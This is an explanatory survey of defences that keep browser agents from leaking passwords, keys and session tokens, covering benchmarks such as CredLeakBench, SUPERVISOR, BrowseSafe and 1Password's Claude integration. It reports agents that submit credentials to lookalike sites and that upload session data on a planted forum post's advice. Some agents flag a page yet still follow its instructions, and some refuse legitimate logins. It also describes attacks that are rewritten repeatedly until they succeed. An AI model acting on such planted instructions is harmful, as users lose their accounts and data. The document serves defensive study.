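A secret can also leak without leaving the site. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a malicious Instagram message led an agent to collect contact names or parts of messages, which it could send back through Instagram's chat. SOPGuard would not block this transfer because the data stays within one origin. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the same-origin policy is the wrong rule for agents, because it allows harmful transfers within a site and obstructs useful ones between sites.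 For instance, a user might want an agent to collect laptop specifications from several shops and put them in an online notebook.

SPIDES instead gives each part of a page two labels. One records whether the site's operator vouches for the content, and the other lists who may read it. The software hides untrusted or confidential parts from the model and puts placeholders in their place. If the model asks to see a confidential part, the software narrows the list of sites to which the agent may send anything afterwards. In simplified form, the agent may send data to site *d* without approval only if

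$$d \in R_{\text{seen}} \cap R_{\text{sent}}$$

Here $R_{\text{seen}}$ is the set of readers allowed to receive everything the model has seen so far, and $R_{\text{sent}}$ is the set allowed to receive the data it is about to send. If GitHub had labelled a private repository as readable only by the user and GitHub, the BioShocking puzzle's site would be in neither set. SPIDES also blocks important actions on trusted sites, such as changing an account, when untrusted content may have influenced them.

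Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five models on 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, using 28 linked websites they had built. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has seen untrusted content. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard. No attack had succeeded against SOPGuard on its own benchmark, but the new tests included leaks within a site and unwanted actions, which SOPGuard was not built to stop. SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

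The zero result follows from the design as long as the labels are correct, as they were on the test sites, where the researchers supplied them. On the open web, site operators would have to add the labels, and few have a reason to do so yet. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as both reliable and public, so an unlabelled repository could leak its keys to any site, much as it does now.

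### Which controls stop which route

| Route | Controls that help | Controls that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a stored secret | Locking the password manager, barring the agent from the vault's website, and removing keys from files the agent can open | A check on login forms, since the agent may read the secret on a genuine site and send it out in a web address |
| Using a live session | A separate browser without the user's logins, and approval before changes to an account | Hiding the password, since the user has already logged in |
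| Passing on text that contains a secret | Checking outgoing text for secrets, and tracking who may receive it | A vault, since the code or key in the text was never stored there |

Trail of Bits recommends using a separate browser as a short-term measure. This would have kept the company's testers out of Gmail, but it also prevents the agent from working in the user's accounts unless the user logs in again.

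A password vault can block part of the first route. 1Password lets Claude sign in to websites without seeing the password. After the user approves, the extension enters the password directly into the page. This protects logins stored in the vault, but it would not have protected the SSH details in the BioShocking repository.

Rules about sites are hardest to apply to text that contains a secret, because the user may have chosen the recipient, as with the meeting notes in 1Password's benchmark.

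## Checking the destination before a credential is sent

Unlike a forwarded email, a login has a correct destination that software can know in advance. The password for a rail operator's account belongs on the operator's site, so a program can compare that site with the page the agent is on before the password leaves. A complete check has four steps:

1. Identify the service the credential belongs to. The answer should come from the record in which the user saved the password, and not from the name or logo on the page.
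2. Look up which origins may receive the credential. The list has to exist before the visit, and it may need several entries because some companies handle sign-in on a separate domain.
3. Find out where the form will send the data. A form can submit to a different address from the page that displays it, so a correct address bar is not enough.
4. Decide whether the task needs a login at all.

Let *b* be the service, $A(b)$ the set of origins that may receive its credentials, *w* the page, *f* the address the form submits to and *T* the user's task. As before, $o$ gives the origin of an address. The agent may enter the credential only if

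$$o(w) \in A(b), \quad o(f) \in A(b), \quad \text{and } T \text{ requires an account at } b$$

Ordinary code can test the first two conditions by comparing text, but testing the third requires understanding what the user wants. The overlay in the train-fare example fails the first condition, and it would fail the third even on the operator's own site.

A genuine site that runs contaminated code can meet all three conditions and still leak the password, because a script can send what the agent types elsewhere, regardless of the address the form gives.

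### Fifteen fictional services

Ahmed and colleagues built CredLeakBench to measure how well models choose a destination when no software enforces the choice. They invented 15 services in eight categories, including banking, health and government, and gave each one an official domain, a login page and account data. Each phishing case in the first two settings below is paired with a legitimate case that has the same service, type of request and security guidance but uses the official address.

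| Setting | The agent's job | Phishing cases | Legitimate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Sign in to a named service at a link the user supplies | 256 | 256 |
| Autonomous | Triage an inbox, with no request to sign in | 128 | 128 |
| Recovery | Monitor an inbox where a phishing message usually concerns a genuine matter, such as a bill | 832 | 192 |

The leak rate is the share of phishing runs that leaked account data, and the false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate runs in which the agent did not submit the form it should have submitted. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging the agent's success on the two kinds of case:

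$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(100 - \text{leak rate}) + (100 - \text{false-refusal rate})}{2}$$

In the directed setting, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 31.2% of phishing runs and failed to submit the form in 6.6% of legitimate runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on phishing runs (68.8%) and legitimate runs (93.4%), was 81.1%. An agent that always refused or always signed in would score 50%.

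The table gives all three measures in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Directed: balanced accuracy | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals | Autonomous: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 83.2 | 1.8 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 81.1 | 1.8 | 88.3 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
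| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 70.8 | 14.1 | 43.8 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 70.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 65.4 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 12.8 | 55.3 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 56.6 |

When triaging an inbox, Opus 4.8 has a balanced accuracy only five points above that of an agent that refuses everything, even though it is excellent at avoiding leaks.

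"False refusal" is a harsh name for what happened in the inbox tests, though. The measure counts an agent as failing whether it ignored a genuine account notice or reported the notice and left the sign-in to the user. The user had not asked for a login, so an agent that reported the notice may have done what many people would want.

In some cases, a second page after the login asked for identity or financial details. Agents that had submitted the password generally filled in that page too, so one wrong decision about the destination could expose those details as well as the password.

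### The right hostname over plain HTTP

Ahmed and colleagues gave each phishing case one of eight cues that something was wrong. The table shows the leak rate for each cue in the directed setting, which had 32 phishing cases per cue.

| Cue | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hostname, but unencrypted HTTP | 90.6% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Correct name with the wrong ending (top-level domain) | 43.8% | 34.4% | 50.0% | 40.6% |
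| Bare IP address instead of a name | 34.4% | 6.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| Page shows one service, hostname names another | 25.0% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Service's name placed under an unrelated domain | 21.9% | 9.4% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Lookalike character in the hostname | 15.6% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| One-letter misspelling | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Certificate warning before the login form | 9.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

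The HTTP cue accounts for a large part of the total leaks. Opus 4.8 leaked in about 29 of the 32 HTTP cases and in about 80 of all 256 phishing cases. Without the HTTP cases, its leak rate would fall from 31% to about 23%, and Sonnet 5's would fall from 20% to about 10%.

It is debatable whether using the official hostname over plain HTTP amounts to phishing. If nobody interferes with the connection, the password reaches the right company. But someone on the same network could read the password in transit, or serve a false page under the official hostname, because plain HTTP gives the browser no certificate to verify. Submitting a password over HTTP is a mistake, but it shows little about whether a model can recognise a lookalike site. Many real sites also redirect visitors to HTTPS, whereas the simulation only changed the address shown to the agent. The overall leak rates therefore overstate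 how often these models accepted a false site.

Opus 4.8 leaked in 9% of cases with a misspelled hostname and in 44% with the wrong ending. An agent can detect a misspelling by comparing the hostname with the service's name on the page, but it needs the official domain to detect a wrong ending. No model could have learned that domain in training, since the services are fictional, and half of the directed cases withheld it. Part of the leak rate therefore reflects missing information. A model might do better with a famous bank whose address was in its training data, but a user's local clinic would probably be as unfamiliar as these fictional services.

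### What the official domain changes

Ahmed and colleagues compared four kinds of security support in the directed setting. Each cell gives the leak rate followed by the false-refusal rate, both in per cent.

| Support | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 / 18.8 | 31.2 / 25.5 | 71.9 / 25.0 | 83.9 / 5.2 |
| General advice to act safely | 53.6 / 7.8 | 23.4 / 24.0 | 70.3 / 21.9 | 88.5 / 6.8 |
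| Official domain, with an instruction to compare | 12.0 / 0.0 | 12.5 / 1.0 | 22.4 / 1.6 | 71.9 / 15.6 |
| A tool that compares the address with the official domain | 12.5 / 0.0 | 12.5 / 4.2 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 62.5 / 23.4 |

General advice made little difference. When GPT-5-mini was given the official domain and told to compare the destination with it, its leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the legitimate logins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. The design doesn't separate the effect of the domain from that of the instruction, but the instruction would be hard to follow without the domain.

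Most of the remaining Claude leaks may come from the HTTP cue. Each level of support covers 64 phishing cases, and about eight of them (12.5%) use HTTP. Both Claude models still leaked at almost exactly that rate, as they would if they leaked in every HTTP case and in none of the others. This is an inference, because Ahmed and colleagues do not break the leaks down by cue and support together, but it fits their observation that a correct hostname over HTTP passes the comparison rule. If it is right, telling the agent to compare the whole origin, including the protocol, could remove most of these leaks.

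How often cautious wording causes false refusals also depends on whether the agent has the official domain. Some users in the test asked the agent to verify the site before signing in and to stop if it couldn't. Compared with neutral requests, these cautious requests cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 59.9% to 9.4% but raised its false-refusal rate from zero to 46.9%, or about 30 of 64 legitimate logins. Only about two of its refusals, across all types of request, occurred when it had the official domain or the checking tool, so at least 28 of the 30 came when it had nothing to check the address against. These refusals still leave the user's task undone, but supplying the domain would fix this better than telling the agent to be less careful.

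Cautious wording interfered more with legitimate work in the inbox tests. Each of the five commercial models leaked in at most 3.1% of runs, but they left between 95.8% and 100% of legitimate requests undone.

Neither setting reproduces a banner that interrupts another task. In the directed tests, the user had asked for the login and supplied the false link, so the leak would still have happened if the agent had first checked whether the task needed a login. That check could stop an attack from an unexpected banner before the agent looked at the address.

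### Getting a real bill paid after a phishing message

An agent that rejects a phishing message may leave a real problem unsolved. In the recovery tests, the user's account needed attention, and the agent could find the official address in its account records or in an earlier email. A run counted as a recovery if the agent sent the correct password to the official site and no account data to the false one. The agent did not have to pay the bill or finish whatever else the account needed.

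Recovery rates ranged from 0% to 27.7% over 672 cases where recovery was possible. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, but it also leaked data in 10.4% of cases and left 61.9% unresolved. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when its records held the full login address and in 17.3% when an old email gave only the domain. In the second group, it had to find the domain and then build an address from it, so the comparison does not show which step was harder.

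The user's wording mattered at least as much. GPT-5-mini recovered in 54.2% of cases when the request sounded hurried, 25.0% when it was neutral and 0% when it was cautious. A cautious user may have wanted the agent to ask first, so the 0% recovery rate is not clearly a failure.

Opus 4.8 had a recovery rate of zero, but it leaked nothing and flagged the request in 722 of the 768 main recovery cases, which gives the user a chance to act. Gemini 3.6 Flash recovered in 13.1% of the feasible cases, but it ignored the message in 559 of the 768 and flagged it in only 57. A user with an overdue bill would probably prefer Opus 4.8's warnings to Gemini's occasional successful login, even though Gemini has the higher recovery rate.

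### SUPERVISOR and the scope of the task

CredLeakBench mostly tests whether an agent can find the right recipient. SUPERVISOR, Wu and colleagues' defence against AgentBait, focuses more on whether the user's task calls for an action. It runs between the agent's reasoning and the part of the program that operates the browser, so it can stop an action before the browser performs it. To save time, it runs its checks only when new page elements appear or the agent is about to do something sensitive.

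SUPERVISOR's environment check extracts facts from the agent's background information, such as the email address of a company's recruiter. When the agent reaches a button, link or form, a language model compares the nearby text and code with those facts. If the agent is about to reply to an address that differs from the recruiter's by one letter, the check should find the conflict. SUPERVISOR can also send links to an outside safety service, but this was turned off in the tests because the pages ran locally.

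The intention check compares the action with the user's request. At the start of the task, SUPERVISOR sets two limits:

- The permission limit covers the kinds of action the task allows: navigation, risky clicks such as downloads and authorisations, or writing and submitting content.
- The sensitivity limit covers the data the agent may enter: ordinary text such as a search term, personal information such as a phone number, or sensitive identifiers such as financial credentials.

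A request to enrol in an online course, for example, allows the agent to fill in forms with personal information. If the page then asks for a credit card, filling in the form is still permitted, but the card details exceed the sensitivity limit, so SUPERVISOR blocks the agent from entering them and issues a warning. A request for train fares should set a lower limit, which would stop the agent from typing a password even on the operator's genuine site.

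SUPERVISOR lowered AgentBait's average success rate from 67.5% to about 15%, a relative reduction of 78.1%. With SUPERVISOR, the rate ranged from 11.8% on LiteWebAgent to 19.6% on Browser Use. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt reduced the average by only 35.5%, and AGrail, another defence that checks each action, reduced it by 63.9%.

SUPERVISOR increased running time by 7.7%. On 500 ordinary tasks, it lowered the average completion rate from 81.7% to 79.0%, compared with 72.4% under AGrail. The tasks came from WebVoyager, a general set of browsing tasks, mostly searches and lookups, so the small drop is weak evidence about how often SUPERVISOR would block a login the user needed.

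The reduction may also be larger than users would see in practice. Wu and colleagues built the attacks from conflicts with the facts and with the user's goal, then built a defence that looks for those two conflicts. Many of the prompts included the fact that exposed the deception or explicitly stated what the user forbade, and real users seldom provide either. The researchers leave open how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

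Wu and colleagues examined 50 attacks that got past SUPERVISOR and found three kinds of error. SUPERVISOR missed contradictions on pages with a lot of text, set the limits too loosely when the request was vague, as with "complete the form", and classified borderline data, such as an office address, as not personal.

All three are errors of judgement by the language model inside SUPERVISOR. Changing that model made little difference on a sample of 100 tasks. The average attack success rate stayed between 16.6% and 18.2% across seven models, from a small Qwen model to GPT-5. The researchers conclude that the design matters more than the model. The result could also mean that the tasks contained some conflicts that every model could spot and others that every model missed.

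LoginTrap's banners are a harder case because they can present the login as necessary without contradicting any information the agent has. Guo and colleagues conclude that defences in the task instructions, the system prompt and a supervisor of the agent's actions reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. They give no figures for the reduction, so it is unclear whether supervision outperformed written instructions by as much as it did against AgentBait. They recommend that future defences check whether the original task needs a login, as well as whether the page looks suspicious.

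### Advice, tools and enforced rules

Destination checks differ in how much they rely on the model. With a written rule, the model has to remember to apply the rule, make the comparison and act on the result. A checking tool makes the comparison in code, but the model still has to call the tool and act on the result. With an enforced rule, the program can block the submission regardless of what the model does.

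CredLeakBench tests a "vault policy", which is an instruction to release data only on the official domain, not an enforced restriction. In the inbox tests, this instruction cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate from 16.7% to 6.2% but raised its false-refusal rate from 31.2% to 87.5%. For GPT-5.6-luna, leaks fell from 43.8% to 12.5% and false refusals from 87.5% to 40.6%. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the policy's wording.

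The checking tool generally worked better than written advice, but weaker models still used it poorly. With the tool available, Qwen3.5-9B leaked the password in 39.1% of directed phishing runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 62.5%. Even a correct check protects the password only if the agent calls the tool and follows the result.

Under Ahmed and colleagues' definition of a leak, a program that required the official hostname, HTTPS and a valid certificate would block all eight cues with any model, though they did not test such a program. Its performance on the open web would depend on the list of approved origins. Like a password manager, it would refuse a legitimate login on any domain missing from the list, such as that of an outside sign-in provider. An attacker who persuaded the user to approve a false entry would defeat the check for that service.

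The program also has to recognise the credential. It can search each submission for an exact copy of a known password, but a model that can read the password might split it across two fields or put it in a message. Software that fills in the password itself, and only at the saved origin, avoids this problem because the model never needs to read the password.

Code is less suited to deciding whether a task requires an account. "Find the cheapest train" and "show me my booking" could lead to the same page, but only the second justifies signing in. SUPERVISOR uses a model for this judgement. A sensible design would let the model block an unnecessary login but never approve an origin that the code has rejected. A mistake by the model could then leave the user's task unfinished or allow a needless login at the right company, but it would not send the password to the wrong one.

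### Screening the page before the model reads it

Developers can also try to catch an attack before it reaches the agent by using a page screen, a separate model that examines the content the browser returns and blocks or flags hostile instructions. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Perplexity and Purdue University developed for browser agents. The researchers tested it on 3,680 pages, some with planted instructions and nearly all with harmless features that resemble them, such as hidden form fields.

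BrowseSafe had an F1 score of 90.4%, compared with 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pages that contain an attack, with recall, the share of attacks flagged. Perplexity's dataset page, *BrowseSafe-Bench*, gives a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 84.1%, so BrowseSafe rarely raised a false alarm but missed about 16% of the attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that researchers at the security company Lasso bypassed BrowseSafe 36% of the time after a few hours' work with standard techniques.

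Detectors tend to miss the attacks most like a login banner. Zhang and colleagues averaged the balanced accuracy of more than 20 detectors. The average was about 91% for instructions hidden in code comments but only about 75% for instructions worked into a visible paragraph. It was also about 75% for text that avoided obvious commands, compared with 85% for explicit orders.

A newer version performs much better on attacks from real sites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, assembled 38,675 pairs of pages, most of them with instructions that a deployed browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. The two pages in a pair differ only in whether the attack is present, so a detector cannot succeed by learning which topics or layouts attackers favour. Their small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, scored as follows in per cent:

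| Form of the page | F1 | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.3 | 1.4 |
| Markdown (simplified text) | 93.3 | 7.4 |
| Accessibility tree | 93.0 | 5.8 |
| Screenshot | 93.3 | 6.1 |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models, had an F1 of about 91% on the three text forms and flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If false alarms were independent, a screen that wrongly flagged 14% of pages would interrupt about 78% of ten-page tasks, and one that wrongly flagged 1.4% would interrupt about 13%. Ordinary pages might cause fewer false alarms than these test pages, which came from sites where someone had planted an instruction.

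An agent may still ignore the result when its own model is used to screen pages. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on the attacked pages and, in a separate test, classify those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the same page in the classification test. Similarly, agents in Scammer4U voiced suspicion but submitted the data anyway.

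Attackers can also revise a page until it works, as Guardio did with Comet. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the original instructions from the web succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of seven agents. When other models rewrote the instruction after each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and 95.4% against Kimi K2. These attacks had various goals, so the rates don't measure password theft. For goals that required the agent to change something in an application, the rates were lower, at 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5.

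*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed without eliminating any class of attack, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. This is a good reason to back up detection with a destination check, though an enforced check can also fail when its list of destinations is wrong.

A more basic problem with screens is that login banners that only state a false condition could easily be absent from both the training data and the test. Chen and colleagues started their collection mainly from pages that an existing detector had flagged. They then had three models vote on whether each page contained an instruction that tried to redirect an agent from its task, and kept pages with at least four votes out of six. A notice that only says members must sign in to see prices contains no such instruction,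 so this process could miss it, as could the scans of the open web. The collection does include fake verification requests, so a screen may catch banners that openly direct the agent.

Better training would not fully solve this, because a false login page can have the same wording as the real one. For most of CredLeakBench's cues, the two pages differ only in their address, so a screen that reads only the page content would have to pass both or block both. A screen that also had the address and the official domain could tell them apart, but it would be making the same comparison as the destination check.

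## Keeping the password hidden from the model

A destination check is hardest to get around when the same program also fills in the password. The model requests a login, and separate software checks the page's address as a password manager does, enters the password and reports whether the sign-in worked. The password never appears in the text the model reads, so the model cannot repeat it in response to a banner.

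Hiding the password is not enough without the address check. If the software fills in the password wherever the agent asks, an agent fooled by a false login page can still have it entered into the attacker's form. Some products hide the password but make the address check optional.

### One login with 1Password for Claude

Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, announced a product that does both. It has been available on Macs since 16 July 2026. Before the first login, the user pairs the Claude and 1Password desktop apps, and 1Password verifies through the operating system that the Claude app really comes from Anthropic. As 1Password describes it, each login then goes as follows:

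1. Claude asks for a login, names the site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as an unverified claim, which it uses only to search for matching logins and to show the user what Claude asked for.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user the request, with any matching login already selected. The user can approve it, choose another login or refuse. Approval lasts only for the agent's current session.
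3. The desktop app sends the approved login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it in memory for at most nine hours.
4. The extension compares the page with the websites saved for that login and fills in nothing if they don't match.
5. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If it did not, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.
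6. Claude learns whether the sign-in succeeded. It can also see the login's title, username and saved websites, but not the password or one-time code.

In the train-fare example, the overlay on the false site might lead Claude to request the rail operator's login, and the user might approve the request because the prompt shows a familiar name. The extension would then detect that the page's address is not the operator's and leave the form empty, so the attacker would not get the password even after deceiving both the model and the user.

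Claude works from screenshots, so it has to stop taking them during step 5. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that whatever is visible in one of the agent's tabs becomes part of the conversation. A one-time code usually appears in plain digits, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome could read even a password displayed as dots.

The extension also has an Agentic Mode, which hides its interface and locks the rest of the vault whenever a compatible agent controls the browser. This addresses the kind of weakness Zenity exploited in an unlocked 1Password extension. According to Cohen and Culea, the mode works even for people who never connect Claude to 1Password.

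All of this comes from 1Password's description of its design, which includes no results from attacks on the finished product. The company cautions that buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work, and that the integration does not yet support passkeys.

An earlier 1Password service does the same for agents that run on remote computers. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) announced early access for customers of Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents. The service's encrypted channel connects the user's device to a copy of the extension in the remote browser, so the user can approve logins there.

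### Placeholders in agent frameworks

Developers who build their own agents can hide a password behind a placeholder. In Browser Use's open-source framework, which Guo and colleagues used for LoginTrap, the developer supplies the password under a name such as "x_pass". The model reads and writes only that name, and the program puts the real value into the form field after the model has chosen its action. Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* advises developers to turn off screenshots as well, because they could show the model the password.

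The developer can make the secret available on every website or restrict it to particular domains. Without the restriction, a login banner works much as before. An agent that accepts the banner writes "x_pass" into the fake form, and the program replaces that placeholder with the real password.

The newest version of the company's cloud service is stricter. The developer lists the hostnames where the program may type each secret, and the program checks the hostname of the frame containing the field against that list. A shop's page can embed frames from other companies, such as a payment form or an ad, and approving the shop's hostname does not approve theirs.

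The list is still looser than an origin match. It takes bare hostnames, so it cannot by itself distinguish HTTPS from the plain HTTP that misled most models in CredLeakBench. Each entry also covers every subdomain. Browser Use acknowledges that once the program has typed the secret, the page can read it, and so can an agent with direct access to the browser's controls. A placeholder therefore hides a password from an agent only if the agent's tools can't inspect the filled field.

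Anchor Browser, another company that runs browsers for agents, offers similar placeholders. Its *Secret values* describes the restriction to matching domains as an option developers can use for more security.

### A credential manager that was itself a model

If code does not decide where the password may go, a model has to decide. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested an arrangement in which one model held the passwords and other models asked for them. The paper mainly compares single agents with teams, using a test environment called WebMASLab that gives both the same tasks, tools and underlying model.

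The team's dispatcher passes the task to one of five specialist agents, which handle shopping, social media, forms, research and files. Only the Credential Manager agent can read the logins saved in the user's Chrome browser. It can fill in fields but cannot open pages or click, and its instructions forbid it to give passwords to the other agents. The design resembles a password manager.

In the Vault Mirage experiment, the user asks the AI system to reply to an email and look at the product link in it. The link opens a login page that carries Amazon's name but has an unrelated hostname. The shopping specialist trusts the page's Amazon banner and asks the Credential Manager to sign in. The Credential Manager then fills in the user's Amazon login without checking the address.

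Malla and Siby ran the experiment with four models under three conditions: standard instructions, hardened instructions with added security rules, and a "reasoning" mode in which the agent writes a plan first. They ran each combination of model, architecture and condition 12 times, for a total of 288 runs. The attacker received both the username and the password in 241 runs, and only one of them in two more. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker received both.

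| Model | Single agent, all conditions | Team, all conditions | Team, standard instructions | Team, hardened instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 92% | 58% |

Giving the passwords to a separate agent made little difference for three of the models, which leaked almost every time anyway. For GPT-5.4, the leak rate rose from 11% to 69%, which is too large a change to put down to chance with 36 runs on each side. Malla and Siby think the cause is lost context. Each agent passes on a summary of the job, so the Credential Manager receives a routine request for an Amazon login that no longer mentions where the link came from.

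The benefit of hardening is much less certain. With it, the GPT-5.4 team's leaks fell from 11 in 12 runs to 7, which could easily be chance. Leaks fell by the same amount for that team with the reasoning mode, but the single GPT-5.4 agent's leak rate rose from 0% to 33%.

The hardened instructions also left out the most useful rule, which is to compare the page's hostname with the site saved for the login. They required the Credential Manager to check its full context, distrust text on the page and send a password only to the intended field. Ahmed and colleagues found that an instruction to compare domains, together with the official domain, cut leaks sharply for most models. Vault Mirage is therefore a poor test of how much a well-written rule could reduce leaks.

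In five runs, the agent noticed that the page's title didn't match its address. It searched for a login saved under the page's real hostname and found none. A password manager would have stopped there, but in three of the five runs the agent searched again under Amazon's name and submitted the login it found.

The 288 runs all repeat one task with one false page, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such teams would leak passwords in general. The failure occurred because a model alone decided whether the password belonged on the page, even though only one agent could read it. Software that filled in the Amazon login only on Amazon's own site would have left the form empty in every run, regardless of the model.

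### Session tokens in WebMASLab

In another experiment, called Header Heist, the same researchers tested whether agents would give away a session token. The user asks the agent to buy a product and to look online for a fix if anything goes wrong. The checkout always fails with a session error, and a planted forum post offers a fix that ends with the agent uploading the shop's session data to the attacker's site. The table shows how often the attacker received the complete data, averaged over the three conditions.

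| Model | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 seems to be safer in a team, but mostly because of mistakes rather than caution. In 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, and a team that makes this mistake so often would fail at legitimate tasks too.

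Hardening helped more here than in Vault Mirage. It eliminated complete leaks for Sonnet 4.6 in both arrangements, and for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as single agents. The teams running Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 still leaked, as did GPT-5.2 in both arrangements. The file-handling agent this time had a specific rule to check that an upload's destination matched the one the user had named. Malla and Siby also found that hardened single agents often didn't open the forum post, while hardened teams opened it about as often as before.

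Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of runs and leaked the data in 32%, so it did both in at least a quarter of runs. The researchers looked for warnings in the agent's final answer, which came after the upload.

A vault would not have prevented any of these leaks, because the token did not exist until after login and was never in the vault. (WebMASLab's remaining experiment, which makes the agents in a team hand a task back and forth until the program crashes, involves no credentials.)

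### Scripts that read the filled field

Even when the origin matches, scripts on the genuine page can read a filled-in password. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and limits the exposure by submitting the form immediately. *Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav et al., 2024) cites a survey of 100,000 popular websites in which at least 2% to 3% of the pages had tracking scripts that collected passwords, perhaps unintentionally in many cases.

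Gautam and colleagues built a prototype that closes this gap. The password manager fills in a fake password, and the browser replaces it with the real one in the outgoing request, after the point where scripts and extensions can read it. The browser does this only if the request is going to the origin saved for that password, so a script that sends the contents of the field to an attacker sends the fake password.

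The researchers modified the Firefox browser and the password manager Bitwarden to work this way. The login process worked on 554 of 573 popular sites (97%), and on the others the password manager could go back to ordinary filling. They designed it for people, but it would suit agents well. An agent that inspected the field would find only the fake password, so there would be no need to stop it from reading the page. But the change has to be made in the browser itself, which a password company cannot do alone.

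### Brokers that carry out the request

A broker goes further and performs the authenticated action itself, so the secret never reaches the agent or the page. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype for API keys and SSH keys. The agent first asks for permission to take one kind of action, such as sending requests of a fixed form to one address at one company. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session.

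When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the request's destination, size and content structure. It then adds the key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply. For SSH, the broker runs approved commands on an approved computer and compares that computer's host key with a saved copy, so an attacker's machine that had taken over its hostname would fail the check.

In tests with prompts that tried to make the agent reveal an API key, two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time. CapSeal never leaked it, because its design keeps the key from the agent. The other security tests did not distinguish the three systems, since none of them leaked an SSH key or used a credential outside its permitted scope. Every legitimate request succeeded under all three. CapSeal added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH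 command, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

Brokers work well for services that accept requests from programs, but they help less on ordinary websites, where the agent has to click through pages in a browser that is already logged in.

### Sixteen probes of a working vault

The company Corvic sells a vault that works on a similar principle. An agent's code names a connector, for instance the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the key to requests for the host that someone has configured for that connector. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, who work for Corvic, begin with how a secret does damage when there is no such barrier. They divide the process into five stages:

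1. Introduction: someone puts a secret into a message, a prompt, a file or a tool's settings.
2. Propagation: copies of it appear in the conversation history, logs, stored memory and generated code.
3. Trigger: a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake leads the model to disclose or misuse it.
4. Execution: the secret's permissions let the agent or a thief read, change, publish or delete things.
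5. Persistence: a thief goes on using the secret after the session has ended.

A vault prevents introduction and propagation because neither the model nor its code can read the credential. It does much less to prevent execution, since an agent that has never seen the credential can still order a destructive action that the credential permits.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 probes from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. All 16 gave the results they had written down beforehand. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code held no key. They found no key in the program's settings, in 12 common storage locations or in the request as the code had prepared it. Three outside services that repeat back what they receive returned no key, and a request to OpenAI failed for lack of one, which showed that the vault had not sent GitHub's key elsewhere.

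These results support the claim that the vault sends a key only to its configured host, at least for direct requests. They don't show how well the system would resist an attack. The company was testing its own product, the sample was small, and none of the tests used planted instructions to steer a model. Kenney and colleagues also did not test redirects, browser tools or a configured host that an attacker had taken over. They present the work as a functional check and name an injection benchmark as the most useful next step.

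One connector sent an economic data service's key in a header, but the service required it in the web address and rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but the agent could not do its job. A developer in a hurry might paste the key into the prompt, which would again expose it to the model.

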